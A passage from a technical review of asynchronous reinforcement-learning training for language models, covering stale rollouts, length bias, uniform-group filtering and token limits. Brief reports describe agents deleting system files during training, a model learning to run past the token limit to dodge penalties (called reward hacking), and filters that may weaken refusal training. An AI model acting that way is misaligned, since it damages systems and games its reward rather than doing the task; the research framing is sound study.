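This gives each response a target probability. Take four rollouts with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0, and $\beta=1$. Then $\hat V\approx0.36$, and the loss is zero when the correct response is 1.9 times as likely as it was under the generating policy and each wrong one 0.7 times as likely. At that point the push stops, however many updates the trainer makes on the same data. (In their experiments, Ritter and colleagues set $\beta$ separately in the two formulas.)

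Ritter and colleagues used OAPL to train a 14-billion-parameter model to write code in two rounds. In the first, the trainer made about 400 updates before the generating policy received new weights. The resulting model matched or slightly beat DeepCoder, a public model trained from the same starting point with a variant of GRPO, and used about 200,000 rollouts instead of 650,000. The comparison somewhat favours OAPL because they reported the best of four checkpoints and could not reproduce DeepCoder's published score. Still, ordinary GRPO would be expected to fail at a lag of 400 updates, given how early it failed at a lag of 32.

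### Variety across repeated attempts

Ritter and colleagues also measured how varied the model's answers were. They trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on mathematics with OAPL, refreshing the generating policy every 50 updates, and with GRPO on rollouts at most one step old. Entropy collapsed under GRPO but not under OAPL. OAPL scored higher on single attempts and also solved more problems on average with up to 256 attempts per problem. Ritter and colleagues credit both the infrequent refreshes and OAPL's built-in penalty for moving away from the generating policy. The experiment can't separate these causes because the two methods differ in objective as well as lag, but it shows that training on old data doesn't necessarily make a model's answers more alike.

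The choice of correction may also affect how varied the model's attempts are. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on old mathematics rollouts. With the separate anchor, the model solved 14.2% of AIME 2024 problems per attempt and 33.8% at least once in 32 attempts. With KPop, a method that leaves out some tokens, it solved fewer per attempt (13.1%) but more at least once in 32 attempts (38.0%). The gap over 32 attempts is little more than one problem out of thirty, so it is only weak evidence of a difference in variety.

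### Masking stale tokens and correcting the baseline

KPop is one of the methods that *mask* tokens, which means removing them from the update when their probabilities under the current policy and the policy that generated them differ too much. Unlike clipping, a mask removes a token whether its probability has risen or fallen. Ritter and colleagues object that this may remove tokens the model could have learned from, and the tokens whose probabilities have changed most are often the ones recent training focused on.

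Zhao and colleagues compared such methods at a staleness of 6 on BrowseComp-Plus, the research task from the start of this section. All the runs used PPO, which trains a second model to predict the baseline.

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| PPO without further correction | 20.6% |
| KPop | 18.3% |
| IcePop | 23.1% |
| Separate anchor | 24.5% |
| BRACE | 26.9% |

One of the masks helped, but the other did harm. BRACE, the paper's own method, corrects the baseline instead of the tokens. A model trained on old rollouts predicts how well the old policy would have done, so its baseline is wrong for the current policy. The error is largest at the start of a response, because the two policies can still diverge over most of the text. BRACE adjusts the prediction for the policies' differences over the next 100 tokens and relies on the actual reward after that. Adjusting for the entire response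 would mean multiplying thousands of ratios, which would make the result unstable.

### Is training with a staleness limit equivalent to synchronous training?

A staleness limit doesn't guarantee that the model will turn out as it would have with fresh data, though engineers often assume it does. Fu and colleagues prove that for any rollout written by several versions, there is a single policy that would have generated it in the same way. In the earlier example, this policy uses version 10's probabilities for the first 6,000 tokens, version 11's for the next 9,000 and version 12's for the rest. The result justifies correcting each token by the probability its own version gave it. But the combined policy is not the current one, and the proof doesn't establish what the trained model will be like, so it doesn't support treating the limit as a guarantee. Hu and colleagues show that if each update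 changes the policy by a limited amount, the penalty for using old data grows at most in proportion to the number of versions allowed, so a staleness limit caps the penalty but doesn't remove it.

The experiments are mostly too imprecise to show equivalence. In the 7-billion-parameter AReaL comparison, the asynchronous model scored about the same as the synchronous one on AIME 2024 (63.1% and 63.0%) but lower on AIME 2025 (47.3% and 50.0%). In the runs on eight GPUs, AIME 2024 scores ranged from 29.9% to 34.1% across staleness limits, with no clear trend. Differences of two or three points could be noise or a real effect, and single runs aren't enough to distinguish them.

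Where the effect is larger, it contradicts the claim. Zhao and colleagues used BRACE and varied only the limit. The score fell from 0.39 at a limit of 5 to 0.35 at 10, and to about 0.30 at limits from 15 to 50. All of these runs were stable, so an engineer watching only for collapse would have missed that the score fell by about a quarter. Stability can also be temporary. The run with a lag of 8 in *GAC* looked healthy for only 200 steps.

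Models trained with and without lag could score equally on the training task and still have learned different things. As with mismatched engines, a proper test would compare them on prompts from outside that task, using several random seeds. Until someone runs this test, a lag limit of 1 or 2 is the easiest to defend, because it gives most of the speedup with little loss of accuracy where researchers have measured it.

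## Which rollouts reach the training batch

A staleness limit also tends to exclude slow rollouts, because the longer a rollout takes to generate, the more likely it is to exceed the limit. More generally, when the trainer doesn't wait for every rollout, the order in which they finish affects which ones the model learns from. In the training system that *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes, the trainer takes whichever rollouts have finished when it needs a batch, and at the start of a run these are mostly short.

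### Why early batches are short

DeepSeek generates rollouts asynchronously for nearly all its RL training. It reports in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), which covers a 552-billion-parameter model, that short responses dominate the first batches. The Korean company Upstage describes the same bias in its *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) and warns that a model could learn a false connection between length and reward.

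To see how the bias arises, suppose an inference engine works on 1,000 rollouts at a time and starts a new one whenever one finishes. Half of all rollouts take 1 minute and half take 10. Every 2 minutes, the trainer updates the model on the rollouts that have finished and been scored.

The first long rollouts finish at minute 10 and, after scoring, reach the sixth update at minute 12. The five earlier updates use only short rollouts, and their batches shrink from 500 rollouts to about 6 because long rollouts gradually fill almost every slot. The sixth update receives about 1,000 rollouts, of which 750 are long. In later batches, the share of long rollouts swings around one half by smaller and smaller amounts, because the engine starts equal numbers of both kinds and eventually has to finish equal numbers.

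The bias becomes permanent if the system discards every rollout that spans more than four updates. A 10-minute rollout spans at least five, so the model never learns from one. The engine still spends 10 of every 11 minutes of slot time, or about 91%, generating long rollouts that are then discarded.

*VenusRL* (2026) uses a rule of this kind to train software-engineering agents, whose rollouts can run to 300 turns. It discards any rollout generated by three or more versions of the weights. To limit the number discarded, it moves a rollout to the front of the queue once it reaches the last permitted version. *VenusRL* argues that this keeps long rollouts from waiting indefinitely, because only a limited number of newer ones can overtake them. Priority works well against delays in the queue, but it can't save a rollout that would take too long even without waiting. The reward curves nearly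 matched those of two other systems, but those systems ran with the same settings, so the comparison doesn't show how the discarding rule affects learning.

### The remedies in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Solar Open 2

As a remedy, DeepSeek limits how many rollouts from each dataset can run at once, which controls how much of the batch each dataset supplies. It also throws away some of the short rollouts that return early, until the mix of lengths settles.

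DeepSeek also changed how it starts new rollouts. Originally, it launched several extra batches at the start and added a full batch after each update, which caused severe oscillations in its training metrics. It then tried starting a new prompt whenever a whole group finished, but slow rollouts delayed their groups and generation stalled. The final version counts finished rollouts from any group and starts a new prompt once enough have finished to make room for that prompt's group.

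Upstage instead delays the first update until the engine has generated several batches' worth of rollouts, which gives the long ones time to finish. The system then sorts the waiting rollouts by length, divides them into bins and draws from every bin, so that each batch covers the full range of lengths. Within each bin, it takes the stalest rollout first, before that rollout expires.

Upstage also avoids discarding a whole rollout because its beginning is old. Its system counts a token as fresh if it is no more than a set number of updates old, accepts a rollout if a large enough share of its tokens is fresh, and leaves the stale tokens out of the loss. In the example above, with a limit of four updates, 80–90% of the tokens in each long rollout would be fresh, so a threshold below 80% would admit all the long rollouts. But the excluded tokens would always come from the beginning, so the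 model would learn how to start a task only from the short rollouts, even though an agent often makes its plan at the start of a long task.

These developers' reports suggest that the bias is large enough for engineers to notice and correct. But neither developer gives a comparison with and without these remedies, so we can't tell from the reports how much the bias changes the finished model.

### Restarting, discarding and postponing slow rollouts

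Interruptions can create a lasting bias toward short responses even without a staleness limit. In DeepSeek's computing cluster, more urgent jobs can interrupt a rollout at any time, and hardware fails regularly. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) calls it mathematically incorrect to regenerate an interrupted response from scratch, because short responses are more likely to survive. Suppose interruptions arrive at random, on average every 10 minutes. A 1-minute response then has a 90% chance of finishing, and a 10-minute response has a 37% chance. If attempts are split evenly between these two lengths and each restart samples a new response, only 29% of the finished responses are long. DeepSeek avoids this bias by saving every token as the model generates it and resuming from the last one.

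Engineers can also start more rollouts than they need and stop once enough have finished. *StaleFlow* (2026) points out that this filters out the slowest ones. *Seer* (Qin, He and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on a 72-billion-parameter model that reads text and images, using *APRIL*'s method, which carries unfinished rollouts over to the next step. The share of long outputs was much lower than in ordinary synchronous training. Some of this shortage may have been temporary, since the unfinished rollouts return later. *Seer* suggests that the shortage could harm the model, but did not test this.

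Their own system keeps every rollout. Responses to the same prompt tend to have similar lengths, so the system uses an early response to estimate how long the others will take and first starts the groups it expects to be longest. It also divides rollouts into pieces that can move between GPUs. The system generated 43% more tokens per second than the method that carries rollouts over, so a developer may not have to accept a length bias to gain speed.

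*SortedRL* provides the clearest measurement of an effect on learning. It trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. The system gives the trainer short responses first, but loads no new prompts until the trainer has used all the current ones. With this restriction, the model reached a validation score of about 2. When the system kept loading prompts and took whichever responses finished first, the score stayed below 1 and stopped improving. Loading eight batches of prompts at once also hurt learning, while loading two gave a learning curve much like that of ordinary training.

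With the restriction in place, training on short responses first may even help. The system's on-policy version raised Qwen2.5-32B to 23.3% on the AIME 2024 math problems, compared with 19.7% for ordinary training, but the model scored lower on the easier GSM8K problems (92.0% against 95.2%). However, this version also used fresher rollouts than the baseline, so the order of the responses may not explain the gain. It restarts interrupted responses from scratch, which DeepSeek warns against, but its models still wrote longer answers than baseline models with similar validation scores.

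*RollPacker* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues) postpones the slow prompts. For a batch of 128 prompts with 8 responses each, the system starts 160 prompts with 10 responses each. It trains on the first 128 prompts that reach 8 finished responses and queues the other 32. After four rounds the queue holds 128 prompts, and the system runs them in one long round without cutting any responses off. Training ran 2.03 to 2.56 times as fast as with VeRL, partly because of other improvements, and average validation scores followed nearly the same curve over about 80 steps.

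This changes which responses the model trains on, although Gao and colleagues argue that it changes only the order of training because every prompt is eventually used. In the short rounds, the two slowest of every ten responses never reach the trainer. Suppose both slow responses are correct, along with two of the eight fast ones. The success rate is 40% over all ten responses but 25% over the eight used for training, and the slow, correct responses are not reinforced. This is a small-scale version of Hu and colleagues' objection to discarding slow rollouts. The matching accuracy curves suggest that losing these responses does little harm to mathematics, code and question answering, but they wouldn't reveal a gradual shift towards quicker answers.

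Crashes can also keep rollouts out of the batch. Upstage leaves out rollouts that fail because of the training environment, since the model shouldn't be penalized for a broken server. DeepSeek counts a crash as a failure if the agent caused it; its agents sometimes deleted system files or even the whole file system. A system can follow both policies only if it can tell whether the agent caused a crash. If it mistakes the agent's damage for a server fault, it drops the rollout, and training doesn't discourage the behavior.

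### Groups in which every rollout scores the same

A rollout can also finish on time and still teach the model nothing, if every reward in its group is the same. *DAPO*'s method of replacing such groups is called dynamic sampling. In the notation of *Writing-Zero* (2025), it keeps a group only if the number of correct rollouts is more than 0 and less than $G$. If each rollout succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of a uniform group is

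$$p^G+(1-p)^G$$

| Success rate | Uniform groups, $G=8$ | Uniform groups, $G=16$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 0.003% |
| 0.9 | 43% | 19% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 85% |

The formula is symmetrical, so it gives the same result for a problem the model solves 1% of the time as for one it solves 99% of the time. With groups of 8, the engine has to generate about 13 groups at either rate to get one the trainer can use.

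Uniform groups contribute no group-relative reward gradient with or without the filter, so the filter acts by changing the mix of the batch. Suppose half of the prompts are dangerous requests, which the model correctly refuses 99% of the time, and the other half are mathematics problems, which it solves 50% of the time. Filtering reduces the share of refusal groups from half to 7%, but the remaining refusal groups are the only ones that had a reward gradient before filtering. On average, the filter makes the reward-driven update larger and less noisy without changing its direction. If the loss includes a KL penalty, the filter also removes the pull towards the reference model that the uniform groups would have supplied.

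This implies that a behavior the model already shows almost always, such as a refusal, gets little direct training while training on other prompts keeps changing the shared weights. This is an inference, since these experiments did not track refusals. Training would partly correct a decline in refusals, because if the refusal rate fell from 99% to 90%, the share of refusal groups with a usable gradient would rise from 8% to 57%. This correction works only if the refusal prompts stay in the training set and the reward scores the responses to them correctly.

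Some filters remove that protection. *ReNCE* (2026) trains only on prompts where at least half of the rollouts are wrong, and permanently removes any prompt that the model solves more than 80% of the time. It reports clearly better results than the plain filter, and for a mathematics model the rule saves a lot of generation. If the same rule were applied to refusals, it would remove the prompts that could reveal a later decline. *DARE* (2026) is safer for behavior that a developer wants to preserve. It keeps easy and hard prompts but samples them less often, partly to reduce the risk of forgetting easy skills. In one version of its formula, the sampling weight is proportional to $d(1-d)$, where $d$ is the estimated failure rate. A prompt that the model fails 1% of the time would then appear about 4% as often as one it fails half the time.

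Other methods are designed to avoid generating uniform groups. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) describes one, GRESO, that becomes more likely to skip a prompt each time that prompt produces a uniform group. This saves the generation time that dynamic sampling spends on groups it then drops, but it would also be slower to detect that a behavior had started to get worse.

Dynamic sampling can't create a training signal from problems the model never solves. *AdaC-GRPO* (2026) trained a model on difficult visual Sudoku puzzles with *DAPO*, and 99.7% of the groups were uniform, with every rollout wrong. The paper's own method, which adapts the difficulty of the puzzles as the model learns, reduced the share of uniform groups to 54.7%. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that dynamic sampling concentrates training on a narrow range of medium-difficulty problems, and gives hard prompts extra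 rollouts instead.

*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) raises another objection, which is that on hard prompts the filter strengthens the penalty for wrong answers much more than the reward for right ones. A correct answer to a hard problem nearly always belongs to a mixed group, so the filter hardly changes its average advantage. Most wrong answers belong to groups where every answer is wrong and the advantage is zero. Once the filter drops those groups, the average penalty for a wrong answer grows by a factor of

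$$\frac{1}{1-(1-p)^{G-1}}$$

which is about 15 for $p=0.01$ and $G=8$, and about 7 for $G=16$. This is correct as an average over answers, but it can mislead. Within each mixed group the advantages still add up to zero, exactly as they did before filtering. The factor measures how many zeros have dropped out of the average, and no group punishes its wrong answers 15 times as hard.

### Group size

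Larger groups are more likely to contain both successes and failures, as the table shows, but each group requires more rollouts. At a success rate of 99%, it takes about 104 rollouts to get one usable group with groups of 8, and about 108 with groups of 16. The totals are close because most of the rollouts are needed to get a single failure, which takes about 100 on average whatever the group size. Larger groups did not solve the problem for the Sudoku puzzles in *AdaC-GRPO* either, because the model almost never succeeded.

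Group size also affects the length bias, because a group has to wait for its slowest rollout. In the earlier example, if lengths were independent, a group of 8 would have a 1 in 256 chance of containing only short rollouts. In practice, lengths within a group are similar, so some groups finish quickly and others very late, and the early batches favor prompts that lead to short answers.

Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, generate one rollout per prompt and use a second model to predict the baseline, as in PPO. Each rollout can then enter training as soon as it finishes, without waiting for others from the same prompt. The researchers compared this method with GRPO in groups of 8, using the same 30-billion-parameter starting model and 128 rollouts per batch for both. The model trained on single rollouts scored 3.8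 to 4.3 points higher on four mathematics tests and 2.8 points higher on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. The Chinese developer Z.AI used the method to train GLM-5.2.

These gains don't isolate the effect of group size. Each batch contained 128 different prompts with single rollouts, compared with 16 for GRPO. The new method also added several refinements to the baseline model. A version without most of them scored only 0.7 to 2.7 points higher than GRPO on the mathematics tests. When Hou and colleagues replaced the baseline model with an average of each prompt's last eight rewards, the scores were also well below those of the full method.

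A predicted baseline also changes how training affects established behavior. If the baseline model predicts that a refusal will succeed 99% of the time, a success has an advantage of about 0.01 and a failure about −0.99. Correct refusals are then reinforced slightly but steadily, and a single failure is corrected strongly even without a success to compare it with. This might preserve such behavior better than GRPO does, but it depends on an accurate baseline, and the experiments measured only mathematics and coding.

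When a crash leaves a group short of rollouts, Upstage checks how many are valid. If more than half are, it duplicates some of them to restore the group's original size. Otherwise, it discards the group. For example, if five of eight rollouts are valid, it adds three copies, so some responses count twice for reasons unrelated to their quality.

### The mix of tasks

When a run combines several kinds of task, completion order can also change their proportions in the batch. Each task's completion rate equals the number of its rollouts running at once divided by the time each one takes. If the engine keeps 100 mathematics rollouts running that take 1 minute each and 100 coding rollouts that take 10 minutes each, it completes 100 mathematics rollouts and 10 coding rollouts per minute. To complete equal numbers, coding would need ten times as many slots as mathematics. DeepSeek's limit on each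 dataset can therefore control the mix, but the mix will drift if one task's rollouts get longer during training and nobody adjusts the limits.

A shared queue works better. In the first example, each free slot took the next rollout regardless of type, and the proportions of the types evened out over time. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for four environments, in which rollouts start in a fixed order and the trainer always takes the finished ones that started earliest.

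*Frontis-MA1* (2026) provides evidence that asynchronous training need not distort the mix of tasks. The model trained on machine-learning engineering tasks, where some jobs fail immediately and others run for a long time. Asynchronous collection cut the average step time from 97.0 minutes to 50.8. In two representative runs, the number of steps in which each task appeared stayed within two of the median. These counts show that slow tasks weren't crowded out of training, but not whether slow attempts at each task were.

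Filtering out uniform groups can shift the mix much further than this. In the refusal example, it reduced one task from half the batch to 7%, even though the prompt set stayed balanced. A developer who records only the prompt proportions will misjudge what the model trained on. The actual mix may affect more than accuracy, since one theory links varied tasks to reward-seeking, in which a model chooses actions because it expects its grader to reward them.

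## Stopping long answers at a token limit

Setting a maximum response length is the simplest way to keep slow rollouts from holding up a batch, and it also saves memory. RL recipes usually set one, and the inference engine ends any rollout that reaches it, even in the middle of a sentence.

Many limits are well above the length of a typical response. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's reasoning model, reports that responses in *DAPO* settled at around 5,000 tokens under a limit of about 16,000. Responses in Light-R1, another open recipe, settled at about 9,000 under a limit of 24,000. Tighter limits cut off many more responses. *PAEC* (2026) used a limit below the common 8,192 tokens, and about a tenth of its responses hit it at the start of training. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a first stage of training in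 which 40% of responses hit a limit of about 8,000 tokens.

A truncated rollout usually has no final answer, so the reward function has nothing to check. The model may have been close to a correct solution, or it may have been going in circles. Gholipour and colleagues consider truncation safe only when the learning signal does not depend on how the response ends, for instance when a teacher model scores every token. A reward for the final answer does depend on it, so engineers have to decide how an unfinished response should count. There are three common treatments:

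- **Score it as wrong.** The rollout gets the reward of a wrong answer and stays in the loss.
- **Leave it out of the loss.** *DAPO* calls this *overlong filtering*.
- **Apply a graded penalty.** The reward falls gradually as a response approaches the limit.

### One group under each treatment

Suppose a group has eight rollouts. Four finish with the correct answer, and the other four hit the limit before they finish reasoning. If the unfinished ones count as wrong, the rewards are four 1s and four 0s, so the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5.

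Implementations that leave out unfinished rollouts differ in whether those rollouts still count in the group average. Skywork tested both versions, which give quite different advantages.

| Treatment | Each finished answer | Each unfinished answer |
|---|---|---|
| Score as wrong | +1 | −1 |
| Leave out of the loss, but count in the average | +1 | 0 |
| Leave out of both the loss and the average | 0 | 0 |

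The second row removes the direct penalty on unfinished answers but still reinforces the finished ones. This still somewhat favours short answers, because making the finished answers more likely makes all others less likely. In the third row, the average covers only the four correct answers, which all have the same reward, so the whole group contributes nothing to the update. If one of the four finished answers had been wrong, this version would have given it −1.73 and each correct one +0.58.

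*DAPO*'s graded penalty adds the following term to a correctness reward of 1 or −1:

$$R_{\text{length}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } |o|\le 16{,}384\\[2pt] \dfrac{16{,}384-|o|}{4{,}096} & \text{if } 16{,}384<|o|\le 20{,}480\\[4pt] -1 & \text{if } |o|>20{,}480\end{cases}$$

A correct answer of 18,432 tokens earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A correct answer that finishes at the limit earns 0, which is still better than the −1 for a short wrong one. An unfinished answer earns −2. In the example, the rewards would be four 1s and four −2s, and normalization would turn them into advantages of +1 and −1 again. The penalty changes the advantages only when a response finishes in the last 4,096 tokens. If one of the four correct answers finished at 18,432 tokens, its advantage would be 0.73, compared with 1.08 for the other three.

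### What each treatment teaches

For a single prompt and a limit of $L$ tokens, Skywork splits the average reward into two factors:

$$\mathbb{E}[R]=P(|o|\le L)\times P(\text{correct}\mid |o|\le L)$$

Under a token limit, accuracy is the chance that a response finishes multiplied by the chance that a finished response is correct. Scoring unfinished answers as wrong rewards the model for improving either one. If 60% of responses finish and 70% of those are correct, accuracy is 42%. If training then raises the share that finish to 90%, but only 60% of those are correct, accuracy rises to 54%.

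This is roughly what happened in Skywork's first stage. Training accuracy rose from the start, but over the first 100 steps the rise came mainly from a sharp drop in unfinished responses. Meanwhile, the accuracy of finished responses fell sharply and then recovered slightly. The model's reasoning may not have worsened, because responses to hard problems are more likely to run out of tokens, and when more of them finish, the finished set contains more hard problems.

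Scoring answers as wrong when they are cut off at the token limit trains the model to be brief regardless of how much reasoning a problem needs. On the hardest problems, no attempt finishes, so every reward is zero and the model learns nothing from that group of attempts. The model learns to be brief from problems where some attempts finish in time, and may then be brief on problems that need more reasoning.

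Leaving unfinished rollouts out of both the loss and the average removes the incentive to finish. A rollout heading for a wrong answer can even avoid a negative advantage by running past the limit. When Skywork trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way, the accuracy of finished responses kept rising, but the share of unfinished ones also rose and overall training accuracy fell. Skywork calls this a form of reward hacking. The method brought no benefit when Skywork tested the model with a limit of 32,000 tokens, where responses usually finish.

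A graded penalty lets the developer adjust the trade-off between brevity and accuracy. *StartLux-Decision* (2026), which trains models to reason before making a decision, varied the length at which its penalty begins. Starting at 512 tokens roughly halved the length of the reasoning but reduced accuracy to 52.9%, compared with 61.7% with no penalty. Without a penalty, however, about a third of responses failed to finish within 4,096 tokens, compared with a tenth when the penalty began at 3,072. For the 4-billion-parameter model, a penalty from 2,048 tokens raised accuracy by 2.5 points on problems that had needed fewer than 512 tokens before RL, but lowered it by 5.9 points on problems that had needed 2,048 to 4,095, a loss that an average over both groups would largely hide.

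*Avoiding Overthinking and Underthinking* (2026) proposes checking the answer at several token cut-offs, with an extra term for progress between them. With cut-offs at 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, a response that reaches the right answer after 3,000 tokens would pass two of the three checks, and one that needs 7,000 would pass one. Slow but correct reasoning then earns part of the reward instead of none.

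### When leaving out unfinished answers helps

In *DAPO*'s ablation, the graded penalty added three points to the AIME 2024 score, while overlong filtering added six and also made training more stable. *DAPO* argues that penalizing sound reasoning for its length gives the model a misleading signal about whether the reasoning was valid.

Later experiments suggest that the benefit of filtering depends on the token limit. NVIDIA's *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) compared training a 7-billion-parameter model with and without filtering at four limits. Filtering clearly helped at 8,000 tokens, where about 30% of responses initially exceeded the limit. It helped less at 16,000 and made almost no difference at 24,000. At 32,000, it slightly lowered the model's scores after that stage of training.

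| Test | Limit during the test | With filtering | Without filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 32,000 | 70.2% | 71.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 64,000 | 72.4% | 73.0% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 32,000 | 45.1% | 48.0% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 64,000 | 45.7% | 48.7% |

The AIME differences are small enough to be noise, since the paper puts the standard deviation of such a score at 0.7 points. The programming results are harder to dismiss as noise, and they are evidence against an earlier claim by DeepCoder's developers that filtering helps a model use a longer limit after training.

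*rStar2-Agent* (2025), which trains a model to reason with tools, found that filtering out over-length rollouts had no benefit and that their share increased. Penalizing them again taught the model to repeat itself less. Automatically detecting and removing repetitive rollouts lowered reasoning scores, because useful reasoning can look much like repetition.

These results are consistent if the effect of punishing unfinished responses depends on what the limit interrupts. A tight limit stops a lot of sound reasoning, so punishing unfinished responses adds noise. A generous limit mostly stops rollouts that would never have finished, and these should count as failures. Skywork's result at 8,000 tokens doesn't fit this explanation, because filtering didn't help even though 40% of responses were unfinished.

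*Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) tries to separate the two cases when training coding models. It filters out only a set proportion of the unfinished responses that are not already wrong and whose last 128 tokens differ from the 128 before them. This led to better final performance than filtering out all unfinished responses or none. When all of them were filtered out, performance rose quickly and then declined. The more responses were filtered out, the faster the model's outputs lengthened towards the limit.

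### Raising the limit in stages

Developers can save time by starting with a tight limit and raising it once progress slows. Skywork compared a run limited to 16,000 tokens per response throughout with one limited to 8,000 for the first 540 steps. Both reached about 60% on AIME 2024, and the second run saved around 100 hours over 1,000 steps. When Skywork trained its mathematics model, the 8,000-token stage cut the average response from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400 without lowering accuracy when tested with a 32,000-token limit. Later stages made responses longer again and improved accuracy, so the early limit had not permanently stopped the model from reasoning at length.

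*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* raises the limit in stages, from 8,000 tokens to 16,000, 24,000 and finally 32,000. Accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 48.4% to 44.6% in the first stage, then rose to 56.7% in the second, while a model that had skipped the first stage levelled off at 51.8%. The proposed explanation is that the tight limit teaches the model to compress the reasoning it had learned by imitating a much larger model. Extending the first stage from 1,200 steps to 2,300 brought no further benefit, so a developer can move on before accuracy has recovered.

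Staging therefore seems to do more than save time, although the model that went through both stages also received more training. A developer who looked only at the end of the first stage would have seen a slightly worse model with shorter answers and might have abandoned the recipe.

The staged recipes work because the limit eventually rises. *Athena-Brain Technical Report* (2026) trained the same robot-control model with fixed limits of 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. After 40 steps, the 4,000-token version was substantially worse at complex reasoning, while the 16,000-token version did best and wrote only moderately longer responses.

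A token limit during training can also affect how long a model reasons afterward. *Reasoning Cache* (2026) notes that many models with room for 262,144 tokens almost never write reasoning longer than 16,000 tokens, probably because their developers trained them on outputs of up to that length. Giving such a model more tokens at test time doesn't help, because it stops on its own.

### Using the limit to shorten reasoning

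Some developers set a tight limit because they want shorter answers, and a simple rule can be enough. In *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) give a reward of 1 to correct answers of up to 3,500 tokens and 0 to all others. They also drop the group average, so no answer has a negative advantage. The model learns to imitate its own short, correct answers, and it keeps generating new ones as it trains. The table gives averages over five mathematics tests for two models that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its reasoning model R1.

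| Model size | Accuracy before and after | Average length before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 59.0%, 59.9% | 10,178 tokens, 2,186 tokens |
| 7 billion parameters | 73.3%, 72.8% | 8,199 tokens, 2,454 tokens |

The averages include both gains and losses. The smaller model gained 5.4 points on AIME 2024 but lost 2.7 on AIME 2025. A limit of 3,000 tokens shortened answers fastest but slightly reduced accuracy, while 4,000 tokens gave the best accuracy but required the most training resources. After training with the 3,500-token limit, the larger model still exceeded it on AIME 2025, where its answers averaged 4,039 tokens.

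Zhao and colleagues compare this with ThinkPrune, which uses the same kind of reward but keeps the group average. On the smaller model, ThinkPrune reached 56.8% accuracy with 2,806 tokens. They blame the group average, which makes training actively discourage a correct answer that runs slightly over the limit. This explanation is plausible, but the methods also differ in other ways, including a KL penalty.

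*Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model and scored unfinished answers as wrong. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, token efficiency improved by 71% and average accuracy fell by 1.6 points. Truncation lowered accuracy more on difficult tests such as AIME.

Very tight limits also make correct answers rare. In *TRiMS*, Bian, Luo and colleagues (2026) set a limit of 4,096 tokens and lowered it to 2,048 for any group that already contained a correct answer shorter than that. Early in training, more than half of all groups contained no correct answers. A single correct answer in a group of 16 gets an advantage of 3.87, compared with 1 when half the group is correct, so a few lucky answers can dominate an update. With ordinary GRPO normalization, accuracy on one test fell below 5% partway through training. Bian and colleagues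 avoided this by changing how they divided by the reward spread. Their method cut token use by more than 80% on average, with little change in accuracy on most tests.

*The Halt Vector* (2026) questions whether a reward for the whole response can teach a model when to stop, because a single number has to cover thousands of tokens. In its experiment with length budgets, the median response grew from 4,100 tokens to 4,414, and most of the saving came from the 6.6% of responses in which the model had effectively reached the right answer and then abandoned it. The reductions of about 80% in the other two studies show that a strict cut-off can shorten typical responses, even if a gentler budget only trims the worst ones.

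### Better reasoning or finishing in time

If unfinished answers count as wrong during testing too, a model can score higher just by finishing more often. In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on 100 text-based games and tested it on reasoning problems outside the games. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, accuracy rose from 56.0% to 63.5%, while the share of responses that hit the limit fell from 22.55% to 6.54%. The average response shrank from about 12,100 tokens to 7,700.

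If almost none of the truncated responses counted as correct, the accuracy of *finished* responses fell from about 72% to 68%. This may only mean that more responses to hard problems reached an answer, as in Skywork's training. But it is unclear how much of the gain came from better reasoning. Training on mathematics or code also reduced truncation, so the reduction isn't specific to games.

Testing at several limits helps distinguish the two explanations. A gain that comes only from finishing in time should shrink as the limit rises and disappear once every response can finish. Creus Castanyer and colleagues tested four limits.

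| Limit | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 21.2% | 23.4% | 2.2 |
| 8,000 tokens | 44.1% | 53.3% | 9.2 |
| 16,000 tokens | 54.2% | 62.6% | 8.4 |
| 32,000 tokens | 56.0% | 63.5% | 7.4 |

As the limit rises from 8,000 tokens, the gain shrinks slowly but doesn't disappear. The remaining gain is some evidence of better reasoning, although more than a fifth of the untrained model's responses still hit the highest limit, so a higher one might reduce the gain further. The limit also changes which training looks best. The model trained on mathematics led at 2,000 and 8,000 tokens, while the one trained on games led by 1.2 points at 32,000.

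A token limit can also hide an improvement. *Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compared GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate its own answers that a checker marks correct. Both methods trained Qwen3-4B-Base on synthetic counting problems with a limit of 4,352 tokens. Chaudhry set this limit 25% above the 99th percentile of the length of the base model's correct answers, using the problem type where that percentile was highest. Unfinished answers scored 0 and stayed in the loss.

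On 300 test problems, GRPO scored 77.8% and rejection sampling 66.9%, a difference of 10.9 points. But 7.6% of the GRPO model's answers hit the token limit, compared with 3.1% of the rejection-sampling model's. Chaudhry therefore calculated how much truncation could change the difference. If every unfinished rejection-sampling answer had been right and every unfinished GRPO answer wrong, it would be 7.8 points. The opposite assumption gives 18.4 points, so GRPO leads in either case.

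The same calculation is inconclusive for the *GlyphBench* result. If the reported scores count all truncated responses as wrong, the gain at 32,000 tokens could be anywhere from −15 to +14 points. Bounds like these are useful only when truncation is rare. On Chaudhry's harder test set, 20–55% of the GRPO models' answers hit the limit, depending on the run, and Chaudhry draws no conclusion from that test set.

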